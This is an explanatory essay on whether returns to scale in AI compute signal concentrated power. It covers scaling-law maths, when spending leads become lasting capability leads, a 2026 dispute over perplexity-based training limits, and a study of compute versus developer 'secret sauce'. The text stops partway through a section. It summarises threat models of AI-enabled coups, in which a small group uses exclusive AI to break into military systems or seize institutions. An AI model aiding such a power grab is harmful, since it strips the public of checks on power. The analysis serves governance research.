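# Returns to scale in AI capabilities as a sign of concentrated power

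## What returns to scale means and why it might signal concentrated power

Returns to scale measure how much a process's output grows when its inputs are multiplied. The idea comes from the economics of production, where inputs include workers, machines and raw materials. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main input is computing power, or compute, though data and connections to other systems matter too. The output is a capability, such as translating a contract or picking one face out of a million camera images. Some capabilities keep improving as a developer adds resources, while others work nearly as well on a small, cheap model.

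If a capability keeps improving with resources that only a few companies and governments have, those few may gain power over everyone else. Researchers can measure how a capability responds to compute long before anyone can measure a shift in power, so that response might serve as an early warning. Whether it does depends on what "returns" means. People use the word for how capability changes with inputs, how cost changes with output, and how value changes with capability, and these three relations don't always change in the same way.

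### Capability, cost and value

The relation between capability and compute is the technical one. Its simplest form is

$$Y = kC^a$$

where Y is the output, C is the compute, k is a constant that sets the units, and a is the exponent that does the work. Doubling C multiplies Y by 2 to the power a. When a is 1, output doubles too (constant returns). When a is 0.5, output rises by 41 percent (diminishing returns), and when a is 1.2 it rises by about 130 percent (increasing returns). Economists call a the elasticity of output with respect to compute: one percent more compute gives roughly a percent more output. The table gives the factor by which output grows.

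| Exponent a | Compute × 2 | Compute × 10 | Compute × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 15.8 | 251 |

An actor with more compute can still have a large lead when returns diminish. At a = 0.5, each extra chip adds less than the one before it, but an actor with a hundred times the compute still gets ten times the output. Under this formula, for a given a, the ratio between two actors' outputs depends only on the ratio of their compute. The actor with more compute is ahead for any a above zero, though the lead is small when a is low.

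The exponent is only as meaningful as the measure of output, and a test score with a ceiling will flatten out even if the underlying ability keeps improving. The standard definition of returns to scale, as in the CORE Econ textbook's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers*, also concerns how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If a developer adds compute without adding data, returns may diminish simply because data has become the bottleneck.

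Economies of scale lower a company's cost per user as it gains users. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model that costs another $5 per user to run. With 10 million users, the total cost is $105 per user, including $100 for development. With 1 billion users, development costs only $1 per user and the total falls to $6, though the model is no better. The smaller company cannot match the larger one's price without losing a great deal of money.

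None of this requires increasing technical returns. CORE Econ explains that fixed costs such as research, patents and advertising can make the cost per unit fall as output grows, even where production has constant or decreasing returns. Terminology varies, and CORE Econ uses "economies of scale" for the technical relation and "cost advantages" for the effect of fixed costs. *The Equivalence of Economies and Returns to Scale Revisited* (2013) criticizes most textbooks' treatment of the subject, arguing that increasing returns are sufficient but not always necessary for economies of scale.

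The advantage of size is clearer when cost and capability are considered together. If the company with 1 billion users also recovers $100 from each of them for development, it can spend $100 billion where its small rival spends $1 billion. If all of that goes on compute and a is only 0.3, the hundredfold budget buys about four times the output. Returns are diminishing, but the largest company still ends up with the best system.

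Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, used a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots' answers to calculate that the top model in November 2024 had about a 55 percent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. That lead is worth 55 percent of the market if customers split their work between the two models in that proportion, but the same lead is worth the whole market if every customer buys the better one. Economists use the term positional value when the payoff depends on being ahead of rivals and the absolute level of performance hardly matters, as in an auction or a dogfight. A smarter spell-checker, by contrast, has almost no positional value.

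### What goes in, and who can get it

Training compute produces the finished model, experimental compute goes to trial runs that test ideas and never become a product, and inference compute runs the finished model for users. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, although public discussion tends to focus on training. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

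This matters because most of the remaining money buys knowledge, which can spread to other companies. A follower can read publications, hear rumours, train on data generated by a leading model, or simply learn that something is possible and try to achieve it. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier (the highest general capability at the time) should therefore be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their spending into final training. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they don't settle whether the prediction holds.

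Inference compute is harder to borrow from a leader. Inference took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. An actor with more inference compute can serve more people and run more copies of a model on a private problem. Two actors with the same model can therefore have very different capabilities, and publishing the model's parameters does not by itself close that gap.

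AI developers can use compute without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and reports that one of them, xAI, agreed to rent an entire data centre to its competitor Anthropic. Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips for an afternoon, but renting a data centre takes billions of dollars and a long contract. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says that high fixed costs favour firms able to reserve scarce capacity years in advance, and Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

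Proprietary data costs almost nothing to copy, but its owner can refuse to share it. Korinek and Vipra note that large technology companies control much of the data people generate online, from searches to videos, and that some of them block competitors from collecting it. Developers can use synthetic data instead, which in effect replaces data with compute. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes training data, which mostly affects who can enter a market, from the data that someone feeds into a finished model, which affects the quality and price of the service.

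Integration, meaning a model's links to other systems, sensors and institutions, is the hardest input to buy. Examples are access to a tax database, a feed from a city's street cameras, or a place in a military chain of command. Engineers can build the connection in weeks or months, but permission comes from law, contract or public office, and a rival without it gets no access even if its model is better.

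### From scale to power

Spelled out, the argument that returns to scale signal concentrated power has three links:

1. The capability has high returns to scale, so only a few actors can hold it at full strength.
2. Because few actors hold it, they have an advantage over everyone else.
3. That advantage gives them power over others.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop a version of the later steps of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They argue that the danger comes from exclusive access, because if everyone had such systems, other actors could keep a small group from easily taking over a country. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their reluctance makes one harder to carry out. A leader with sole use of a vast AI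 workforce could develop weapons, look for weak points in a constitution or break into military systems without having to persuade many people to help.

Access to frontier AI is expected to narrow both between projects and inside them. The number of leading projects may shrink as costs rise, because frontier AI, like a natural monopoly, has very large upfront costs and a low cost of serving each additional customer. The first project to automate AI research might pull ahead of the rest, or a government might merge several projects into one for security. Inside a project, executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted use of systems that the public and ordinary staff never see, and AI could replace the researchers who once needed access for their work.

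As its authors say, the whole argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. It also only partly fits the indicator. Rising costs and automated research have to do with scale, but a government merger or an executive's private access does not, so exclusive access could form around a capability whose technical returns are ordinary. Someone watching only for steep scaling would miss it. The authors' worry about inference compute fits the indicator well. They recommend sharing strong models with many independent parties, and add that safeguards are still necessary where a few parties control the compute needed to get the best out of a shared model.

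High returns to scale can also exist without concentrated power. Outsiders may be able to rent the inputs or copy the result, or the market may grow as fast as the required investment. Korinek and Vipra observe that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but the market is also growing, and they found it unclear which would grow faster. The evidence since then leans towards more entry. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight over three years.

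The count of eight developers on the OECD's frontier does not mean that eight can build the most capable system. That frontier consists of the models that offer the best performance at their price, so the maker of a cheap, middling model can be on it. The count also covers only models on sale, and Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

Even a small group of actors may gain little from a capability that only they hold. If they compete to sell it, most of the benefit goes to their customers. In late 2024, many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A capability also gives little leverage if it helps defenders as much as attackers. The worrying case is what Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls asymmetric software access, where only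 one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems. According to the paper, this can happen suddenly or through a small lead that reinforces itself over time.

The step from advantage to power is probably the one people most often take for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that it does has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that ranks the issue among the world's most pressing, acknowledges that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, and that people who are powerful today will fight to stay so. The profile says an actor could get around that resistance by using AI to seize an institution outright,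 by growing rich enough to bypass it, or by interfering with other people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it.

Some less dramatic routes to concentrated power seem more likely to matter soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale or use its influence to shape regulation in its own favour. CORE Econ classes lobbying and campaign contributions as fixed costs, which are more or less independent of how much a firm produces, so they burden the largest firms least.

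### Market concentration and political concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. Use of frontier models scored near 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal firms, and cloud computing scored 1,410. Both are below the 1,800 threshold at which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge chips scored 10,000, a monopoly. If compute is the scarce input, the companies with the most control over it may be ones that don't make AI models.

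A high score does not prove market power, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because an efficient firm can win a large market share fairly. Market power depends on whether buyers can turn to other suppliers, and in packaging and chip printing they mostly cannot.

Political concentration concerns who can make decisions that bind other people, and market shares are a poor guide to it. Market and political concentration can reinforce each other. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a dominant firm has both the money to spend on political influence and good reason to want it. But companies start far behind the largest national economy. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, while that economy accounts for close to a quarter.

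Companies are also subject to laws, so a regulator can fine them and a court can break them up. A state can tax, conscript and imprison people, and it can use AI for these purposes without selling it to anyone, by buying the capability or ordering a company to supply it. A state can also control something that everyone else needs. One country produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, and Akimitsu observes that states exercise this kind of power through export licences rather than prices.

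Returns to scale can therefore signal power for different groups, depending on what a capability requires. A capability that depends mainly on compute favours whoever can finance data centres, which for now means large companies and their investors. One that depends on legal access to records or command over armed forces favours governments, even where the software is cheap. Remedies can also shift power between companies and governments. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

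## When a spending advantage becomes a lasting advantage in capability

The price of a given capability tends to fall quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition. Training a program to label them with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips had improved and researchers had found ways to reach the same accuracy with fewer operations. Smaller developers will probably be able to afford today's most expensive capabilities before long, but by then the largest developer may have better ones.

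### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe this race with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars, hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ stands for hardware and $f_a$ for algorithms, and both improve over time. As they do, the same performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same investment also buys more performance for every developer, including the biggest spender (the performance effect).

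Suppose a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, and some ability appears once performance passes a certain level. After one round of efficiency gains, only the large company has the ability. The firm gains it after a second round and the individual after a third. By then, the large company has newer abilities that neither of the others can reach. AI would therefore appear to be spreading to everyone if one tracked only the first ability, but to be a monopoly if one tracked only the newest.

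One exception to this pattern is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth very little. A voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words, even if the technology allows it. Near a ceiling, the performance effect barely helps the leader, while the access effect keeps helping everyone behind it, so they catch up. The leader may still keep its customers if it used the early years to build its model into products that people find hard to switch away from.

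Thresholds in usefulness favour the leading developer. A language model that can't quite produce coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, while a slightly better one can support a business. If only one of two developers has a model above the threshold, a small difference in performance gives that developer a temporary monopoly.

Small differences also matter in zero-sum competition. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to beat the other's argument.

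Two of the model's assumptions make it understate the leader's advantage. The first is that budgets are fixed, but AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. The second is that everyone shares equally in better methods, but OpenAI, which described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, published almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. A third assumption, that developers can use only the models they train themselves, makes the model overstate the leader's advantage, because small actors can rent a strong model or download one that its maker has released.

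The model can't show how large the lead is, because Pilz and colleagues drew its curves as illustrations and made no claim about how steep the real ones are. If the curve flattens quickly enough, a developer can remain ahead forever by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

### A worked example: the gap in loss

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this is roughly what will happen. By "meek" models they mean those that developers train or run on a small budget. They use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a language model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Their formula is

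$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

where C is the number of operations in training. The 1.7 is a floor, which reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, and no amount of compute gets below it. Compute can shrink only the first term.

Suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about $10^{20}$ operations at the prices the authors assume. The formula gives both a loss of 2.55, which is 0.85 above the floor. Every year, better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers' effective compute therefore grows 3.92 times a year. The first developer never raises its budget. The second multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows about 14 times a year. After *t* years the gap between them is

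$$\Delta L(t) = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

| Years | Ratio of compute | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the growing budget pulls the second developer's loss down much faster. Then that developer gets close to the floor and has little left to gain, while the first developer is still improving thanks to progress that it didn't pay for. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the moment when the gap is widest:

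$$t^* = \frac{1}{0.155 \ln 3.57}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 3.92}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

The gap reaches about 0.20 at that point and falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though by then the second developer has about 340,000 times as much compute.

Year zero in this example is the last year in which the small budget was as good as anyone's. For $1,000, that was 2017 by the paper's estimate. The timing of the peak also depends on the exponent. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057, the gap peaks about a decade after the start. It still closes eventually, but one company's lead could grow for a long time first.

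It's hard to say whether a gap of 0.09 is small. One of the paper's tests measures how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 (a sentence or two) after ten years and 220 after twenty. The trend supports the paper's conclusion, but by this measure the two models are still easy to tell apart after a decade.

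Gundlach and colleagues also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and found the same rise and fall in the larger developer's advantage. The advantage lasted longer when they required a model to get several answers right in a row.

The gap closes much sooner for someone who only wants to run a model and has a fixed amount to spend on each token. The paper estimates that the size of model they can afford grows ninefold a year. Efficient training compute rises with the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the training compute. The data fit this part of the argument fairly well. Among commercial models, the best ones priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best at any price. For training budgets, the paper uses model size as a rough stand-in for compute and describes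 the evidence as inconclusive, though if anything the gap looked constant or growing.

### Why some measures converge and others do not

Loss can't fall below its floor, and exam scores can't rise above 100 percent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed how much depends on these limits. It substantially qualifies the conclusion of the earlier paper, whose three authors also worked on this one.

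They write performance as a function P(C) of effective training compute, and require only that it is smooth and never falls as compute rises. (Loss qualifies once its sign is reversed, so that higher is better.) One developer's compute grows by a factor *a* every year and the other's by a larger factor *b*. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure meek if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0$$

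for every starting point $C_0$ and every pair of growth rates above 1. If the gap stays open, whether it grows or only stays constant, they call the measure mighty.

Every bounded measure is meek. If performance has a ceiling, both developers' scores climb towards the lowest number that the scores never exceed, because both developers' compute grows without limit. The gap between their scores therefore shrinks towards zero. This is true whatever the measure tests, so anyone who scores models from 0 to 100 has guaranteed that the scores will eventually converge.

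For measures without a ceiling, the dividing line is the function log log C. Taking the logarithm of the two developers' compute gives $t\log b + \log C_0$ and $t\log a + \log C_0$. Over time the ratio of these expressions settles at log *b* / log *a*, which is 1.93 in the worked example. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66. A measure that grows like log log C therefore leaves a gap that never closes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek if and only if

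$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0$$

provided that its growth relative to log log C eventually moves in one direction only. Very few useful measures could pass this test. Raising compute from $10^{20}$ to $10^{40}$ operations adds only 0.69 to log log C, and an unbounded measure has to grow more slowly even than that for the gap to close.

The awkward part is that a bounded measure and an unbounded one can describe the same ability. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps, and a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task that it can finish with probability *q* is

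$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

Two models with error rates of 2 percent and 1 percent per step have even odds of finishing tasks of about 35 and 69 steps, respectively. Some years later, their error rates might be 0.2 percent and 0.02 percent. The gap in error rates would have shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.18, but the models would now have even odds of finishing tasks of about 350 and 3,500 steps.

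The error rate per step is roughly proportional to how far the loss is above its floor, so in the worked example it falls as $C^{-0.155}$. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. But the length of task a model can handle rises as $C^{0.155}$. If both developers start with models that can handle an hour's work, then after ten years the fixed budget buys a model that can handle about eight hours and the growing budget buys one that can handle about 60. The developer with the growing budget is then seven times ahead, and after twenty years it is about fifty times ahead, while the gap in loss falls almost to zero.

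Even that may be too low, because the example assumes that the leader's task length grows by half each year. The evaluation group METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, found it doubling about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues used that trend for a stylised projection in which a fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. With their constants, if the two start level, the leader's task length is about 200 times the other developer's after ten years.

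Which measure to use depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between. This engineer can't do better than a perfect score, and the cheap model will come close to that. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so the expensive model's advantage keeps growing. Someone seeking power could be in either position. A model can more or less complete the task of drafting a convincing phishing email, but the number of targets someone can attack has no obvious limit.

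### Positional value

Positional value, the reward for being ahead of rivals, doesn't fit this framework. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins the whole contract even when the scores have almost converged. P(C) can't represent this reward because it depends on only one developer's compute, and the winner is determined by every developer's compute. A little extra compute can also move the whole contract from one developer to another, so the reward doesn't change smoothly with compute.

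Games make the difference easier to see. Researchers often rate players' strength on a scale where a player with strength 7 beats one with strength 1 in seven games out of eight. In several board games, that strength grows as a power of training compute. A player's win rate against any fixed opponent approaches 100 percent as its strength grows, so small models do catch up on that measure. An ordinary phone now plays chess well enough to beat a world champion. But if strength grew as $C^{0.155}$, the big spender in the worked example would beat the small one in about 88 percent of games after ten years, and in more of them every year after that, even though their win rates against human champions would be indistinguishable.

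Positional value can disappear too. If perfect play leads to a draw, two developers who both get close to it will draw most of their games, however unequal their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that returns may diminish at high levels of compute, as players approach perfect play. Real contests are less likely to have a known best strategy, and their rules can change midway. A lasting advantage is therefore more plausible for an actor with a live opponent, such as a trading firm or an army, than for one that only has to complete a fixed task.

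The models above take the ratio of compute as given, but it is partly a result of the contest, because whoever wins a market can use the revenue to buy more compute. Fogelson and colleagues make the related point that the gap in compute can keep growing only as long as bigger models bring in enough revenue to pay for themselves. If revenue has a limit, the gap may shrink, and the big spender could lose its lead even on an unbounded measure.

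### Shared progress and the length of the wait

Convergence depends on progress that the small developer gets for free. The worked example assumes that all progress is free, which is probably the weakest assumption in the argument. Companies keep their best methods secret, and some evidence suggests that new methods help large training runs more than small ones.

The gap in loss is much larger if the fixed-budget developer gets only part of the algorithmic progress. Suppose it gets half, so that its methods improve by a factor of 1.67 a year (the square root of 2.8) while its rival's improve by a factor of 2.8. The gap then peaks at about 0.34 after four years. After ten years it is still 0.21, which is larger than the peak in the original example. If the fixed-budget developer gets none of the algorithmic progress and benefits only from cheaper chips, the gap after ten years is 0.49.

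In both variants the gap still eventually goes to zero. Fogelson and colleagues are right that any steady rate of shared progress is enough for a bounded measure to converge. They also show that the same measures converge, though more slowly, if compute grows only as a power of time instead of exponentially. But a proof that the gap eventually closes doesn't establish how long that takes. In the original example, with all progress shared, the gap doesn't fall to half of its peak until the tenth year.

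If the gap between the leader and a small developer starts and ends at zero, it has to grow before it shrinks. In Fogelson and colleagues' projection for software tasks, the difference in success rates on hour-long tasks peaks at about a third in late 2026. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at almost half about a year later. Harder tasks have later and higher peaks, so at any given time the leader has a large advantage on some tasks just beyond the small developer's reach.

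Ten years may be enough time to gain power that outlasts the technical lead, since an election, a coup or a war takes much less. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of unequal capability a governance window, in which a few trustworthy organisations could learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They acknowledge that small groups could also use it to accumulate influence. The length of the window also matters for export controls. When capability is measured on a bounded scale, restricting a country's access to chips delays its progress but doesn't stop it permanently. The delay can still be useful if the restricting country only needs to be ahead during a particular crisis.

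Shortening the window carries a risk. If a dangerous ability requires a fixed level of performance, the access effect will keep increasing the number of people who can reach that level.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over the same choice of how to measure progress, in a dispute about safety limits. It began when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, as if the model were choosing between about two equally likely tokens at each step. Pachocki also proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief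 executive, and its co-founder Greg Brockman followed with an essay on 30 November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, but named no outside body that would check compliance.

OpenAI's own data suggest that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The company measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. That fall of 0.23 is close to the peak gap of 0.20 in the worked example. The two scales are not directly comparable, because one is for code and the other for general text, but OpenAI's results are a reason not to assume that a gap of that size is trivial.

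The data also cast doubt on the assumption of steady progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. With constant growth rates, the formula in the worked example can only produce a decline that slows down, so either the growth rates changed or the curve did. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data.

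Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praised loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss captures only the first of the two main stages of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. By Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the two measures rank the models differently.

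This is a problem for the theory as well as the proposal. Gundlach and colleagues assume that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, and they are unsure whether their results hold once models learn through reinforcement and from data the models generate themselves. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A forecast based on pretraining loss would have missed that progress.

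Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov used perplexity and release date to predict how 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best models of this type, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carried over to the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. The rest would come from later training and longer reasoning, which also take compute. A limit on one measure might therefore just move the spending race elsewhere. Kaplan makes this argument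 about reinforcement learning and warns that it could be the more dangerous path.

Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore place its models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov corrected for the difference, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data. They worry more about manipulation, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support a limit as part of a wider agreement,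 but warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while it was in force. A company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once and move ahead very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues also list the problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged. One is that nobody knows the floor for loss on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If errors are proportional to the distance above the floor, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would let a model complete tasks about 9 percent longer if the floor is zero, 60 percent longer if it is 0.6, and four times as long if it is 0.68.

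## General-purpose language models: what compute buys and how many firms can pay for it

A company that leads in general-purpose language models might owe its lead to compute or to methods that nobody else knows. If compute is the reason, a challenger needs a similar amount of money. If secret methods are the reason, the lead can disappear when a few employees change jobs, and a small company with a good idea might overtake a rich one.

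### Compute and "secret sauce" in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted the regression

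$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

where y is the corrected score and the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The four components are compute (C), progress shared by everyone in a given period (δ), the developer's own advantage or "secret sauce" (ν), and whatever is peculiar to the individual model (ε).

The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That raises a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 69 percent, or from 85 percent to 93 percent. The same factor adds fewer percentage points when accuracy is already high.

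The equation also expresses the other effects as equivalent amounts of compute. A developer with an advantage of ν does as well as a small developer with $10^{\nu/\beta_c}$ times the compute. Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Shared progress between the first and last parts of the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. Efficiency also varied within companies. After the regression accounted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

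Compute varied even more. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the data, used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the early part. The table breaks down the change between them in log-odds, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 percent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
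|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and its size made up for that. The other column shows developers reaching the same modest score with a fiftieth of the compute, a reduction to which shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally. With small developers included, the compute needed fell by a factor of close to 8,000.

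Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute explains 77 percent of the performance of the earlier frontier model and 88 percent of the later one. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 percent of the differences in performance. Developers can substitute skill for compute to build a decent model, but mostly not to build the best one.

The finding that compute is the main driver of frontier progress is more secure than the exact percentages. The compute coefficient is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and only 0.47 for the larger half. If 0.47 applied to the whole gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. The compute figures for most large closed models are also outsiders' estimates, although compute remains the main driver when the study excludes them.

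The developer effects are least certain for the companies at the very top, which matter most here. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study doesn't show whether these companies have much secret sauce. Some of the efficiency of small models may also come from "teacher" models, whose outputs other developers train on (distillation). The authors include teacher models among the possible ingredients of secret sauce, but the compute figure for a small model leaves out the compute another developer used to train its teacher.

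The data end in March 2025, when the leaderboard that supplied most of them closed. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had data on the compute they used while doing so. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have contributed a great deal since March 2025, and the study can't show whether extra compute yields similar gains in those areas or whether proprietary methods matter more. An exam on which GPT-4.5 already scored 85 percent also can't show much about who can build an agent that works unsupervised for a week.

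### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The regression gives every developer in a period the same multiplier for shared progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the multiplier is the same for all of them.

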